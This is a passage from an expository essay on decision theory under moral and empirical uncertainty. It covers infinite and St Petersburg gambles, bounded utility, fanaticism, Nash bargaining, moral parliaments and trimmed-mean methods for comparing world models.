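which exceeds every finite number. The sum comes from the St Petersburg game, a centuries-old puzzle in which a prize doubles each time a coin fails to land heads. Policy B, which saves about half as many lives, also has an infinite expected utility, so the agent has no grounds for preferring C, although C saves more lives whatever W's size. Any exchange rate above 0 gives both policies an infinite total, however low the agent's credence in W. A policy that saved a life per planet when n was odd and cost one when n was even would have an expected utility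 of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which never settles on a value.

None of this happens if credence falls faster than size rises. If the probability of 2ⁿ planets were 2/3ⁿ, C would save 4 lives in expectation. But Paul Christiano doubts that reasonable credences fall this fast, because some enormous numbers are simple to describe. He thinks certain universes with populations too large to write out in ordinary notation are only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than our own. When he tried to estimate the value of speeding up technological progress, counting value in proportion to population, he could not get a coherent answer.

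### A gamble that is better than itself

Christiano has also shown that the trouble goes deeper than infinite sums. His argument does not assume that the agent calculates expected utilities, or even that it can compare every pair of gambles. It assumes three things about the agent's preferences:

- *Antisymmetry*: the agent never prefers a to b and also b to a.
- *Unbounded utilities*: starting from some baseline, there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would therefore always give up one outcome for an even chance of the next, with the baseline as the alternative.
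- *Dominance*: if the agent replaces every part of a gamble with something better, the whole gamble becomes better. This holds even if the gamble has infinitely many parts.

Let the outcomes be 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on lives saved, and consider a gamble that yields them with the probabilities in this table:

| Lives saved | Probability | Preferred replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | even chance of 0 or 1 |
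| 1 | 1/4 | even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

The agent prefers each replacement to the outcome it replaces, so by Dominance it prefers the gamble with all the replacements made to the original gamble. In the new gamble, the probability of saving 1 life is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the probability of saving 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. The probability of saving nobody is 1/2. These are the original probabilities, so the agent prefers the gamble to itself, which Antisymmetry forbids.

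If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of Dominance is enough for a contradiction. Suppose a gamble saves 1 life with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, saves 9 with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than doing nothing, so the gamble is worse than doing nothing. But if we leave the first outcome by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first outcome and every pair are better than doing nothing, so the gamble is also better than doing nothing.

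Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities. Several people who discussed the argument with him preferred that an agent instead refuse to consider gambles with infinitely many outcomes. He replies that such gambles are hard to avoid. Parents deciding how to raise a child, for example, affect every decision the child might ever face. Another critic objected that St Petersburg gambles cause problems for nearly every theory, so they count little against any one theory. This defence would be stronger if such gambles were unusual, but an agent that is unsure of the size of the universe may already face one.

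### The devil's tickets

Christiano describes his argument as very similar to the one in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), which needs no infinite gambles. In it, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of getting the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years is less than one in 10²¹.

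You could accept every swap and almost certainly end up with nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if, for any certain prize and any probability above zero, it recommends trading it for that probability of some larger prize. You could instead refuse a swap at some point. They call a theory *timid* if it sometimes allows you to refuse any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a slight fall in its probability. Anyone who rejects both recklessness and timidity has to deny that preferences are transitive, since each ticket would be better than the one before but the last would not be better than the first.

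An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if its utility is bounded. If utility is unbounded, then for any prize x and probability p there is a prize with more than 1/p times the utility of x, so a chance p of winning it is better than getting x for certain. If utility is bounded, some prize has utility so close to the bound that no larger prize can make up for a slight loss of probability.

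Beckstead and Thomas then show that recklessness conflicts with dominance principles when the agent considers infinite gambles. Christiano skips that step and derives a contradiction directly from rejecting timidity.

### What the principles do and do not rule out

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how such preferences could cost someone money. Lin values every dollar equally and has a ticket for a St Petersburg game, which is worth more to her than any finite sum. Someone across town offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical game. The ride costs $50, so she goes. On arrival, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home, having wasted $50. She would have gone home whatever the other ticket had paid.

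An agent could be in Lin's position if W had two distant regions of unknown size and the agent could help only one. If it learned the size of either region, however large, it would prefer to help the other.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*, the principle that if you would prefer a to b whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer a to b now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. *Countable Independence* is the corresponding principle for gambles with given probabilities, and is close to Christiano's Dominance. Most decision theorists accept both principles for finitely many possibilities, because people who violate them can choose plans that are sure to turn out worse than others, or pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that these reasons apply just as well when there are infinitely many possibilities,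 as there are for what you might see when you look out of a window.

Russell and Isaacs prove that Countable Independence permits exactly those preferences that can be represented by ranked lists of bounded utilities, in which each utility matters only if all those above it are tied. This is slightly weaker than requiring utility to be bounded. Their example is Maggie, who prefers any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to the park. No ordinary utility function can represent her preferences, but they satisfy Countable Independence. The principle does forbid an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last.

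An agent could therefore put W's bounded utilities at the top of its list and N's below them, so that W's utilities determine its choice whenever its credence in W is above zero. This agent would satisfy Countable Independence, but W would swamp N completely. The impossibility results are good reasons to avoid divergent expectations, but preventing swamping requires a further judgement about how large W's utilities can be relative to N's.

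Russell and Isaacs also have doubts about their own principle. They see nothing wrong with a Methuselah who prefers a chance of extending his life to a certain dollar, however small the chance, if the extension is long enough. These preferences violate the principle if no single lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar.

### Two ways to bound a utility function

People use "bounding" for two different operations. One is to divide a utility function that already has a limit by that limit. Suppose N's utilities can't go beyond 10 in either direction and W's can't go beyond 1000. Dividing N's by 10 and W's by 1000 puts both between −1 and 1. With credences of 0.6 in N and 0.4 in W, B's total is then 0.70, A's is 0.60 and C's is 0.40.

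This operation sets k to 1/100 and changes nothing else. An agent certain of W would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. The method resembles range normalization, except that it uses the limits of the utility function instead of the best and worst available policies. It doesn't work for an agent whose utility function has no limit. If W's limit were a billion instead of 1000, k would be 1/100,000,000 and A would win.

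The other operation passes utility through a curve that flattens out. One such curve is

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x/s)

for gains, with the mirror image, −f(−x), for losses. Here s is the *saturation scale*. Well below s, the curve is nearly a straight line with slope 1/s. A gain of s gets 0.63, and no gain ever reaches 1.

This does change choices within a model, making the agent cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. For example, an agent that is certain of W, with s at 1000, would rather save 550 lives for sure than take a 60% chance of saving 1000. The gamble saves 600 lives on average, but it scores 0.6 × 0.632 = 0.38, while the sure rescue scores 0.42. The same agent would rather take a 60% chance of losing 1000 lives than lose 550 for sure.

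To see the effect on N and W, let the agent's credence in W be 1%, and assume that each policy has only one possible result in each model. The agent starts by treating one unit in W as equal to one in N:

| Policy | No curve | s = 100 | s = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.90 | 0.094 | 0.0099 |
| B | 13.42 | 0.086 | 0.0121 |
| C | 10.00 | 0.010 | 0.0063 |
| D | −10.00 | −0.010 | −0.0063 |

B wins without the curve. With the curve, A wins when s is between about 1.9 and about 203, so A wins at 100 and B wins at 1000. B also wins below about 1.9, because N's values of 8 and 10 are then almost equally close to the ceiling. Nothing in the two models indicates whether s should be 100 or 1000, so choosing s has replaced the choice of an exchange rate.

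The agent has to choose both an anchor and a saturation scale, s. It needs the anchor to put the 10 from N and the 550 from W in the same unit before applying one curve to both. If 100 lives in W count for as much as one in N, the 550 enters the curve as 5.5, and the agent picks A even when s is 1000. Giving each model its own curve wouldn't remove the problem, because the agent would then have to choose two saturation scales.

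The curve limits W's influence, since W can add no more than 0.01 to C's score however many lives C saves. Whether this prevents swamping depends on s. If W's stakes are far larger than s and N's are a small amount d, the ratio of their stakes on the curve is about s/d, which the agent can compare with the odds against W as before. A and B differ by 2 in N, so W needs a credence of about 2% to decide between them when s is 100, but only two in a trillion when s is a trillion.

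### A limit on value or on risk

An agent that uses the curve might believe that the thousandth life matters less than the first, or it might believe that all lives matter equally but be unwilling to give up a certain rescue for a small chance of a huge one.

Baker distinguishes two theories that are both called expected utility theory. According to *Expected Value Theory*, an agent should maximize the expected amount of whatever it values. If it wants dollars, it should prefer a coin toss for $100 to a certain $49, because the toss is worth $50 on average. In *orthodox* expected utility theory, better outcomes must have higher utility, but utility need not rise in proportion to value, so a cautious agent can take the $49.

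The distinction matters for swamping because many theories of value, such as total utilitarianism, put no limit on how much value there can be. Baker cites Bradley Monton, who points out that one can always imagine more orphans who need help, and that each added orphan's wellbeing matters as much as the others'. Under Expected Value Theory, such a theory can swamp an agent that has any credence in it, even if the agent bounds all the other theories. The orthodox theory instead lets the agent leave every theory's values as they are and apply one bounded curve to all of them.

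Baker applies this to the agent that was almost certain of a moderate theory but whose choice was determined by an extreme one, under which one option is worth 1,000,000. Baker's curve, 100 × tanh(x/100), also flattens in both directions. It reduces the 1,000,000 to 100 and leaves the small values almost unchanged, so the option that is best under the moderate theory now wins by about 10 to 5.

Not every account of risk aversion has this effect. In Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent reduces the probabilities of good outcomes instead of adjusting their utilities. It might square them, for example, so that a 1% chance counts as 0.01%. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough prize still outweighs any reduction that leaves the probability above zero.

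One of Baker's two objections to the curve is that it hides large differences in stakes near the limit. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 according to a theory with credence 0.49, and another is worth 10,000 according to a theory with credence 0.51. Each is worth 0 according to the other theory. Both values become 100 on the curve, so the agent picks the second option, although far more is at stake in the first. A higher limit would correct this case, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

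The other objection is that the agent should be unsure whether so much caution is appropriate. If it has some credence in Expected Value Theory, and weighs the two decision theories by how much is at stake according to each, Expected Value Theory will dominate for the same reason W did. Suppose our agent is 99% confident in the curve with s at 100 and 1% confident that utility should rise in a straight line, and it scales the two so that the first life counts as 1 in both. If C saved a billion lives, the straight line alone would add 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 to C's total, far more than anything in N.

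Baker mentions that one could stop this regress by holding that an agent ought to follow the correct decision theory even if it is unsure which one that is. This would protect a correct curve, but it would do little to help an agent find out whether the curve is correct.

### How high should the limit be?

Since so much depends on s, an agent needs a reason to choose one limit over another. Christiano bases his choice on his own preferences between universes of different sizes. Comparing a universe of size 10²⁰ with an equally simple one of size 10³⁰, he says he might care twice as much about what happens in the larger one, or hardly any more, but not 10¹⁰ times as much. Within either universe, he thinks doubling the amount of flourishing is close to twice as good.

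This view is closer to dividing by a limit than to using a curve. It leaves the agent's attitude to risk within W almost unchanged, and lowers the exchange rate as W grows. Christiano accepts that each life therefore matters less if the universe is large. One person who debated this with him found that counterintuitive, and it is hard to see why the size of the universe should affect how important it is to save somebody's life. The person suggested another possible reason for a limit, which is that a large enough universe would already contain every distinct kind of flourishing civilization. That justifies a limit only if further copies add little, and Christiano is not drawn to that idea.

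In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) look to physics for a limit on value. If economic output grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times today's. But nothing travels faster than light, so the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, far more slowly than exponential growth. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, we can never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. The reachable region can store only a finite amount of information, so it has finitely many possible states, and a ranking of those states has only finitely many steps from worst to best.

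Steps in a ranking don't limit how far apart utilities can be, so Sandberg and Manheim also argue for a smallest usable probability. They imagine Robert, who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If he won, he would see a new bank balance and perhaps newspaper reports, but no evidence he could collect would overcome such a low starting probability. They argue that it makes no sense to choose an outcome one could never come to believe had happened, and that such low probabilities are meaningless for decisions. They set the cutoff using the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, roughly e^(10¹²³).

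Robert's case is less persuasive for an agent that cares about more than its own experience. Such an agent could reasonably want to help the distant people in W, even though they may never affect its sensors and it doesn't expect proof that it helped them.

Even if the argument succeeds, the limit is far too high to prevent swamping. If an agent used it as a saturation scale, W would determine the agent's choice at any credence the agent could practically have in W. The argument also assumes one theory of physics, and an agent choosing between world models may be unsure which physics is correct. Sandberg and Manheim accept that if there is any probability they are wrong, infinite expected value returns. Their argument gives the agent a limit within each model that shares our physics, but W might not share it.

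### What a limit costs

A low limit makes an agent pass up enormous gains. With s at 100, saving 550 lives for certain scores 0.996, while a 99.5% chance of saving a trillion lives scores 0.995, so the agent saves the 550. The mirrored curve for losses is worse, because the agent would rather take a 99.99% chance of losing a million lives than lose 1000 for certain. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can be, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

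They also argue that timidity can't be excused as a reluctance to risk something precious. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of succeeding, and saves 1000 lives if it does. A first change raises the number saved to 10,000, but a rescue that would have succeeded now has a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. A second change raises the number to 100,000, or 998 if there is a fault. After a thousand such steps, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and saves nobody if there is a fault. Every step looks like a clear improvement, but an agent with a timid theory must reject at least one. With s at 100, our agent rejects the second, turning down a 9.9% chance of saving 90,000 more people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

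Another drawback is that the agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 1000 people are flourishing in a distant galaxy. The agent can either create a trillion good lives if those people exist, or take a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of creating 1000 good lives if they don't. If the curve applies to the total number of good lives, the first option adds only 0.00002 to the agent's expected utility, because the distant people already bring utility close to its upper bound. The second adds about 0.00005, so the agent prefers it. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could have only trivial value because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

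Bounding utility could reverse the swamping between N and W. W already contains a vast number of lives, so if the curve applied to the total, the agent could gain or lose almost nothing there and would act as if N were correct. The agent could instead apply the curve only to the difference it makes, but then it has to decide what counts as one decision. With s at 100, saving 200 people in one decision scores 0.86, while saving them in two decisions of 100 each scores 0.63 per decision, or 1.26 in total.

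The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be worth more than a certain modest one, partly because he finds the consequences of rejecting it harder to believe. An agent that rejects fanaticism may have to study how well life went in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today. It may also turn down a gamble even though it knows it would accept the gamble whatever it learned about some remote matter.

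Raising s makes odd-looking choices rarer. With s at a billion, an agent would treat the first few million lives almost equally, and such choices would arise only when billions of lives were at stake. But W would then determine the agent's choice between A and B whenever its credence in W was above about two in a billion.

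## Choosing without a common scale

An agent may conclude that it cannot defend any exchange rate between N and W. Its values may not settle how a distant life compares with a nearby one, and it may find equal ranges, equal variances and saturation scales all arbitrary. It still has to pick a policy. One approach is to treat the models as parties to a negotiation and ask what they would agree to, since people often strike bargains without working out whose satisfaction is greater.

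### Multiplying gains

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for people who can all gain by cooperating but disagree about how. The *fallback point* is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. Nash's rule picks the agreement with the highest product of gains over the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a version of this rule to moral theories, in which each gain is raised to the power of the agent's credence. For N and W, the agent maximizes

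(EU_N(p) − d_N)^c_N × (EU_W(p) − d_W)^c_W

where d_N and d_W are the utilities of the fallback in the two models. A policy that is worse than the fallback in either model is ruled out.

Suppose the fallback is policy D. Policy A then gains 10 in N and 1000 in W, so its product is 10^0.6 × 1000^0.4 = 63.1. B gains 8 and 1550, which gives 65.8. C gains nothing in N, so its product is 0. B wins because it has the highest product.

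If all of W's utilities were a million times larger, every product would be about 251 times larger and B would still win. The rule therefore needs no exchange rate, and larger numbers in W can't produce swamping. At a credence of 1% in W, A wins by 10.5 to 8.4, and changing W's unit wouldn't change the winner. How the agent divides up its models doesn't matter either. Two identical copies of W with credence 0.2 each have the same effect as one with 0.4, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4.

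Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing 0.6 × log(gain in N) + 0.4 × log(gain in W), so the rule depends on proportional changes in the gains. Moving from A to B cuts the gain in N by 20% and raises the gain in W by 55%. For small changes, the rule behaves as if one W unit were worth (gain in N)/(gain in W) units of N. At B this is 8/1550, or about 0.0052. The agent therefore has an exchange rate, but it depends on the policy and on the fallback.

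### Where the fallback comes from

Different fallbacks can make any of the three policies win:

| Fallback | Utility in N | Utility in W | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 0 | −1000 | 63.1 | 65.8 | 0 |
| A version of D that does twice the harm | 0 | −2000 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 0 |
| The worst of A, B and C in each model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.5 | 0 |
| A disaster on the local planet | −20 | 0 | 0 | 92.1 | 95.6 |

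In the second row, W has more to lose without an agreement, so its bargaining position is weaker and A wins. In the last row, N is in the weaker position and C wins. Between people, a rule like this rewards anyone who can threaten to make the other side's fallback worse.

Bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so it has no actual outcome when they fail to agree, as a negotiation between two people would. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that no fact settles what would happen in that case. They suggest several candidates, including the worst available result according to each theory, doing nothing, and a *random dictator*, which picks a theory with probability equal to its credence and follows it. For N and W, the random dictator takes A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, which is worth 6 in N and 400 in W. B is the only one of the four policies that is better than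 the random dictator in both.

They prefer a fallback that ignores options like D, which is no better than C in either model and worse in one. But if D were better than C in a third model, it would come back into consideration, as with Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday button.

An extreme fallback can even let an improbable model determine the choice. Suppose the agent has 1% credence in W and can choose only A, C or a lottery between them. If the neighbours would lose more than 990 units under the fallback according to N, and the fallback is no worse than A according to W, the rule picks C outright.

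### Lotteries and separate decisions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let the agent randomize. If A and C are the only policies, and the fallback is the worst result in each model, the best choice is a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The probabilities equal the credences, whatever the stakes.

Suppose one option is worth 1 according to the first theory and 0 according to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third, a compromise, is worth 0.7 according to both. The bargaining rule picks the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Equalizing the theories' ranges and taking a credence-weighted sum picks it over the same span, so bargaining has no advantage here.

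The two methods differ when the compromise is to split a resource. James wants to divide a budget between fighting poverty and helping animals because he is unsure which matters more. If returns don't diminish, maximizing a weighted sum almost always means giving everything to one cause. Under the product rule, he can split the money in proportion to his credences. But he could equally well toss a coin weighted by those credences and give the whole budget to the winner, because the expected gains are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as content with the coin toss.

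This preference for lotteries also explains how the product rule avoids a fixed exchange rate. Riedener's conditions imply such a rate, so the rule must violate at least one of them. It violates Independence, under which a lottery can't be better than every prize in it, because it ranks a lottery between A and C above both A and C.

A more practical difficulty is deciding how much to bargain over at once. Jenny can either kill one person or let two die. She can also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally divided between two theories:

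| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected result is 0 according to both theories. If she bargains over them together, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which is worth 9 according to both. The joint bargain follows each theory on the decision where that theory assigns higher stakes. Bargaining over every decision of her life at once would avoid the problem completely, but nobody can do that.

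In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, quote its conclusion that neither approach is clearly better. They also reply to the problem of separate decisions by arguing that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider four combinations, so she should bargain over them together. This seems right for Jenny, but it would not help her if she learned of the second decision only after making the first.

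### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a less formal kind of negotiation, the *moral parliament*, in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what they decide.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a small party then has something to offer, so a majority has a reason to seek a compromise. The agent lets the delegates negotiate as if there will be a lottery, but then adopts the option with the most votes to avoid acting on one with almost no support.

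If nobody compromises, a lottery with 60 delegates for N and 40 for W is worth 6 according to N and 400 according to W. Policy B is worth 8 and 550, so all the delegates should vote for it. The same holds at any credence in N between 45% and 80%. But if the delegates for N knew that the majority would really decide, they could vote for A.

Most cases don't come with numbers for how good each option is. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates matter too, 10% that all animals do, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Following the most credible theory means ordering the pie, and choosing the option most likely to be permissible means ordering the clams. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. Their prediction is plausible, but someone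 else might imagine the negotiations differently.

Like other methods, the parliament can also produce cycles when it holds separate votes, as in the example with theories R, S and T. Separate votes can also lead to outcomes that are worse according to every theory, as in Jenny's case.

### Dividing the resources

An agent that mainly decides how to spend money can give each theory a budget instead of votes. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is torn between giving her fortune to a deworming programme and to local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should divide it in proportion to her credences. They note that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, seem to follow a similar principle.

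Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives a different answer. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two theories share a scale, each percentage point of her fortune that she moves from soup kitchens to deworming adds 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 to expected choiceworthiness, so she should give everything to deworming.

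Strict division can also waste the money. Suppose Jane is equally divided between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and a view on which creating people is wrong, which favours funding contraception. If each theory spends its half, the effects cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the theories make contracts. Let f, c and m be the shares that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The two theories value the result at

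10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

The fallback is the outcome when the agent spends each theory's budget as that theory recommends. Here that means equal spending on fertility and contraception, which is worth 0 according to both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3 according to both. The agent chooses the contract that maximizes the product of the two theories' gains over the fallback, which here is to spend everything on nets. The credences already set the budgets, so they don't also appear as exponents. Multiplying either theory's values by 10 multiplies the product by 10 for every contract, so the best contract stays the same.

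Dividing the agent's money among the theories in proportion to its credence in each is a less arbitrary fallback than most, because the agent could actually do it. But it assumes that each theory should get that share, which is close to what a method for handling uncertainty is supposed to establish. An agent that values all lives equally and is unsure only how many there are would also save fewer lives in expectation by dividing its money this way.

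Some decisions can't be divided. Suppose the agent could push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him. In one version of the marketplace, the agent pushes him with probability 10%. In another, it takes the most probable action after the theories have made their contracts, which is to leave him alone. The three disagree about whether deciding by lottery is acceptable.

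### Selling votes in small worlds

Delegates who can trade across decisions can also trade across possible worlds. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai imagines two people at a time when physics had not settled the size of the universe. They think it equally likely that the universe can support about 10^120 computing operations or at least 3^^^3. The second number is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future.

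Tom agrees to give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small. Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Eve expects to gain money and Tom expects to lose it. Tom still gains by his own standards if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe, and he thinks it does vastly more.

Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same trade with votes. Suppose a small world and one with a thousand times as many lives are equally likely, and two groups of delegates, each representing a different theory, have half the votes in both. The first group values influence equally in the two worlds, and the second values it in proportion to the number of lives. The second group could give up all its votes in the small world for another tenth of the votes in the large one. Its influence, weighted by lives, would rise from 500.5 to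 600. The first group's total influence would rise from 1 to 1.4, because it would have all the votes in the small world and 0.4 of them in the large one.

Our universe seems to be one of the small ones. If Dai's parliament had made such deals, delegates who care little about the scale of the future would now control the parliament. Dai still seemed to care about scale, and wondered whether to stop caring about it.

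The blogger Larks applied the same idea to differences in people's influence. Under one theory, all that matters is that each person behaves well, so control over any person is equally valuable. Under another, total welfare matters, so control over influential people is more valuable. If influence follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people have far more than most, the least influential 75% of people might have only about 38% of the total impact. If the theories started with equal shares of control, both would do better if the first guided those 75% and the second guided everyone else. Ordinary people would then keep strictly to moral rules, while leaders maximized total welfare. The 38% figure depends on how unequal influence is. With greater inequality, the second theory could still do better by guiding an even smaller group of leaders.

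#### Do unmade deals bind?

Nobody made these deals, so it is unclear why anyone should keep them. One reason comes from updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Dai knew of no specific argument against applying the theory here, but found the conclusion counterintuitive and doubted that anyone knew how to apply the theory to humans. Dai also saw a drawback to forbidding trades, since the agent might then choose one option when another is better under every theory.

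One other answer proposed in the discussion was that the parliament should make deals that depend on what the agent later discovers, instead of permanently transferring power. But Tom and Eve's deal already depends on a discovery, and both of them want it. Another was that learning the size of the universe gives an agent enough reason to change its spending, without any imaginary contract. That explains why the agent would do more for the far future in a large universe, but it doesn't imply that a theory should lose its votes in a small one.

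The case for past deals is weak because it requires a time when the agent had divided its credence among moral theories but knew nothing about the size of the world. Most agents were never in that position, and different accounts of what they would have believed lead to different deals. Deals about questions that are still open are easier to defend. If the agent can commit now to a trade that would increase expected value under every theory, refusing it means choosing an option that every theory ranks lower.

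### Trimmed means and medians

Some methods limit extreme values without bargaining, but they start with utilities that are already on a common scale, so they don't solve the problem of the missing exchange rate. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), for example, assume in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that theories share both a unit and a zero point.

In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning building can either save one person who has collapsed in the room on the right or break into the room on the left, where there is a 50% chance of finding four people. Utilitarianism rates going left at −1 and going right at −2. A deontological theory, which forbids abandoning someone in immediate danger, rates going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000. With 1% credence in the deontological theory, the expected values are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot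 goes right, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favours going left.

Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories *dominant* if that group alone would rank the options the same way as all the theories together, and the remaining theories alone would rank them differently. For k below one half, they call a method *k-fanatical* if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, one can add a dominant group whose total credence is at most k. A method is *Pascalian* if it is k-fanatical for every such k.

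They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian, because one can always add a theory whose smallest gap between options is large enough to outweigh everything else. *Maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst-case value, is Pascalian too, because it ignores credences. They then test two alternatives:

- The *k-trimmed mean* discards the lowest values of each option, up to a total credence of k, and does the same with the highest. It averages the rest. The method is not fanatical at credences up to k, but it is fanatical at any credence above that.
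- The *highest median* picks the option with the highest credence-weighted median, the value with at most half the credence above it and at most half below. It is not k-fanatical for any k below one half.

With 10% trimmed, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. The median gives the same result.

A theory with little credence can still decide some choices under the median, despite the proof that the median is not fanatical. A method is fanatical only if it allows a takeover whatever theories the agent starts with, so the proof needs only one case where a takeover is impossible. Suppose two theories have 49% credence each and a third has 2%. They value option X at 10, 0 and 5, and option Y at 0, 1,000,000 and 4. The medians are 5 for X and 4 for Y, so the agent picks X. The 2% theory decides the choice, although it favors X by only one unit and the second theory favors Y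 by a million.

For N and W, the median follows whichever model has more than half the credence, so the agent takes A. The 10% trimmed mean gives W its full weight when W's credence is 11% and no weight when it is 10%. If one W unit is worth one N unit, the agent switches from C to A between those two credences.

Trimming can also override a unanimous preference, because it may discard different theories for different options. Suppose three theories have credences of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the agent trims 10% from each end:

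| Option | First theory | Second theory | Third theory | Trimmed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | −100 | −200 | 0 |
| Y | 101 | −99 | −90 | −8.1 |

All three theories prefer Y, but X scores higher. The agent discards the third theory's value for X because it is the lowest, and counts its value for Y because it is in the middle.

### When unanimity fails

The *weak Pareto principle* requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil's method adjusts the credences separately for each action. They prove that two conditions together guarantee that a method will violate the principle in some cases.

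The first condition is that if one theory values option *a* more than another theory values option *b*, the method of combining theories must rank *a* above *b* for some set of adjusted credences. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness meets this condition. The second condition is that the context can turn any starting credences into any others, separately for each action. Szabo and Modgil show that two simple rules meet it. One multiplies each credence by scores for how well the theory suits the context, and the other takes the lowest of the credence and the scores. Both then rescale the results to add up to 1.

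In one example, a robot must choose between two rooms. It has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which values the left room at 1 and the right at 0. It has 40% credence in a two-level theory, which applies rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. This theory values the left room at 4 and the right at 3. The robot has little computing power, so it gives a score of 0.1 to every evaluation that requires calculation. The two-level theory evaluates the right room by a rule, so that evaluation scores 1. Multiplying the credences by these scores and rescaling them to sum to 100% leaves them at 60% and 40% for the left room but changes them to about 13% and 87% for the right. The right room then has the higher expected value, 2.61 to 2.2, although both theories rank the left room higher.

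The theorem shows only that some contexts have this effect. If a context affects a theory equally for every action, the weights stay the same across actions and unanimity is safe. An agent could also account for unreliable forecasts inside each theory. If it can't predict what will happen in the left room, it can spread its probabilities over more outcomes and recalculate the expected value, without giving the theory a different weight for each room.

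### Stakes, unanimity and learning

The bargaining methods avoid a common scale by not comparing how much is at stake in different models. They can still account for one decision mattering more than another within the same model, provided the agent bargains over both decisions together.

| Method | Needs a common scale | How it uses stakes | Can it pick an option that every model ranks below another? |
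|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | No | Within each model | Only across separate decisions |
| Moral parliament | No | Within each model, through trades | Only across separate decisions |
| Proportional division with contracts | No | Within each model, through contracts | Only across separate decisions |
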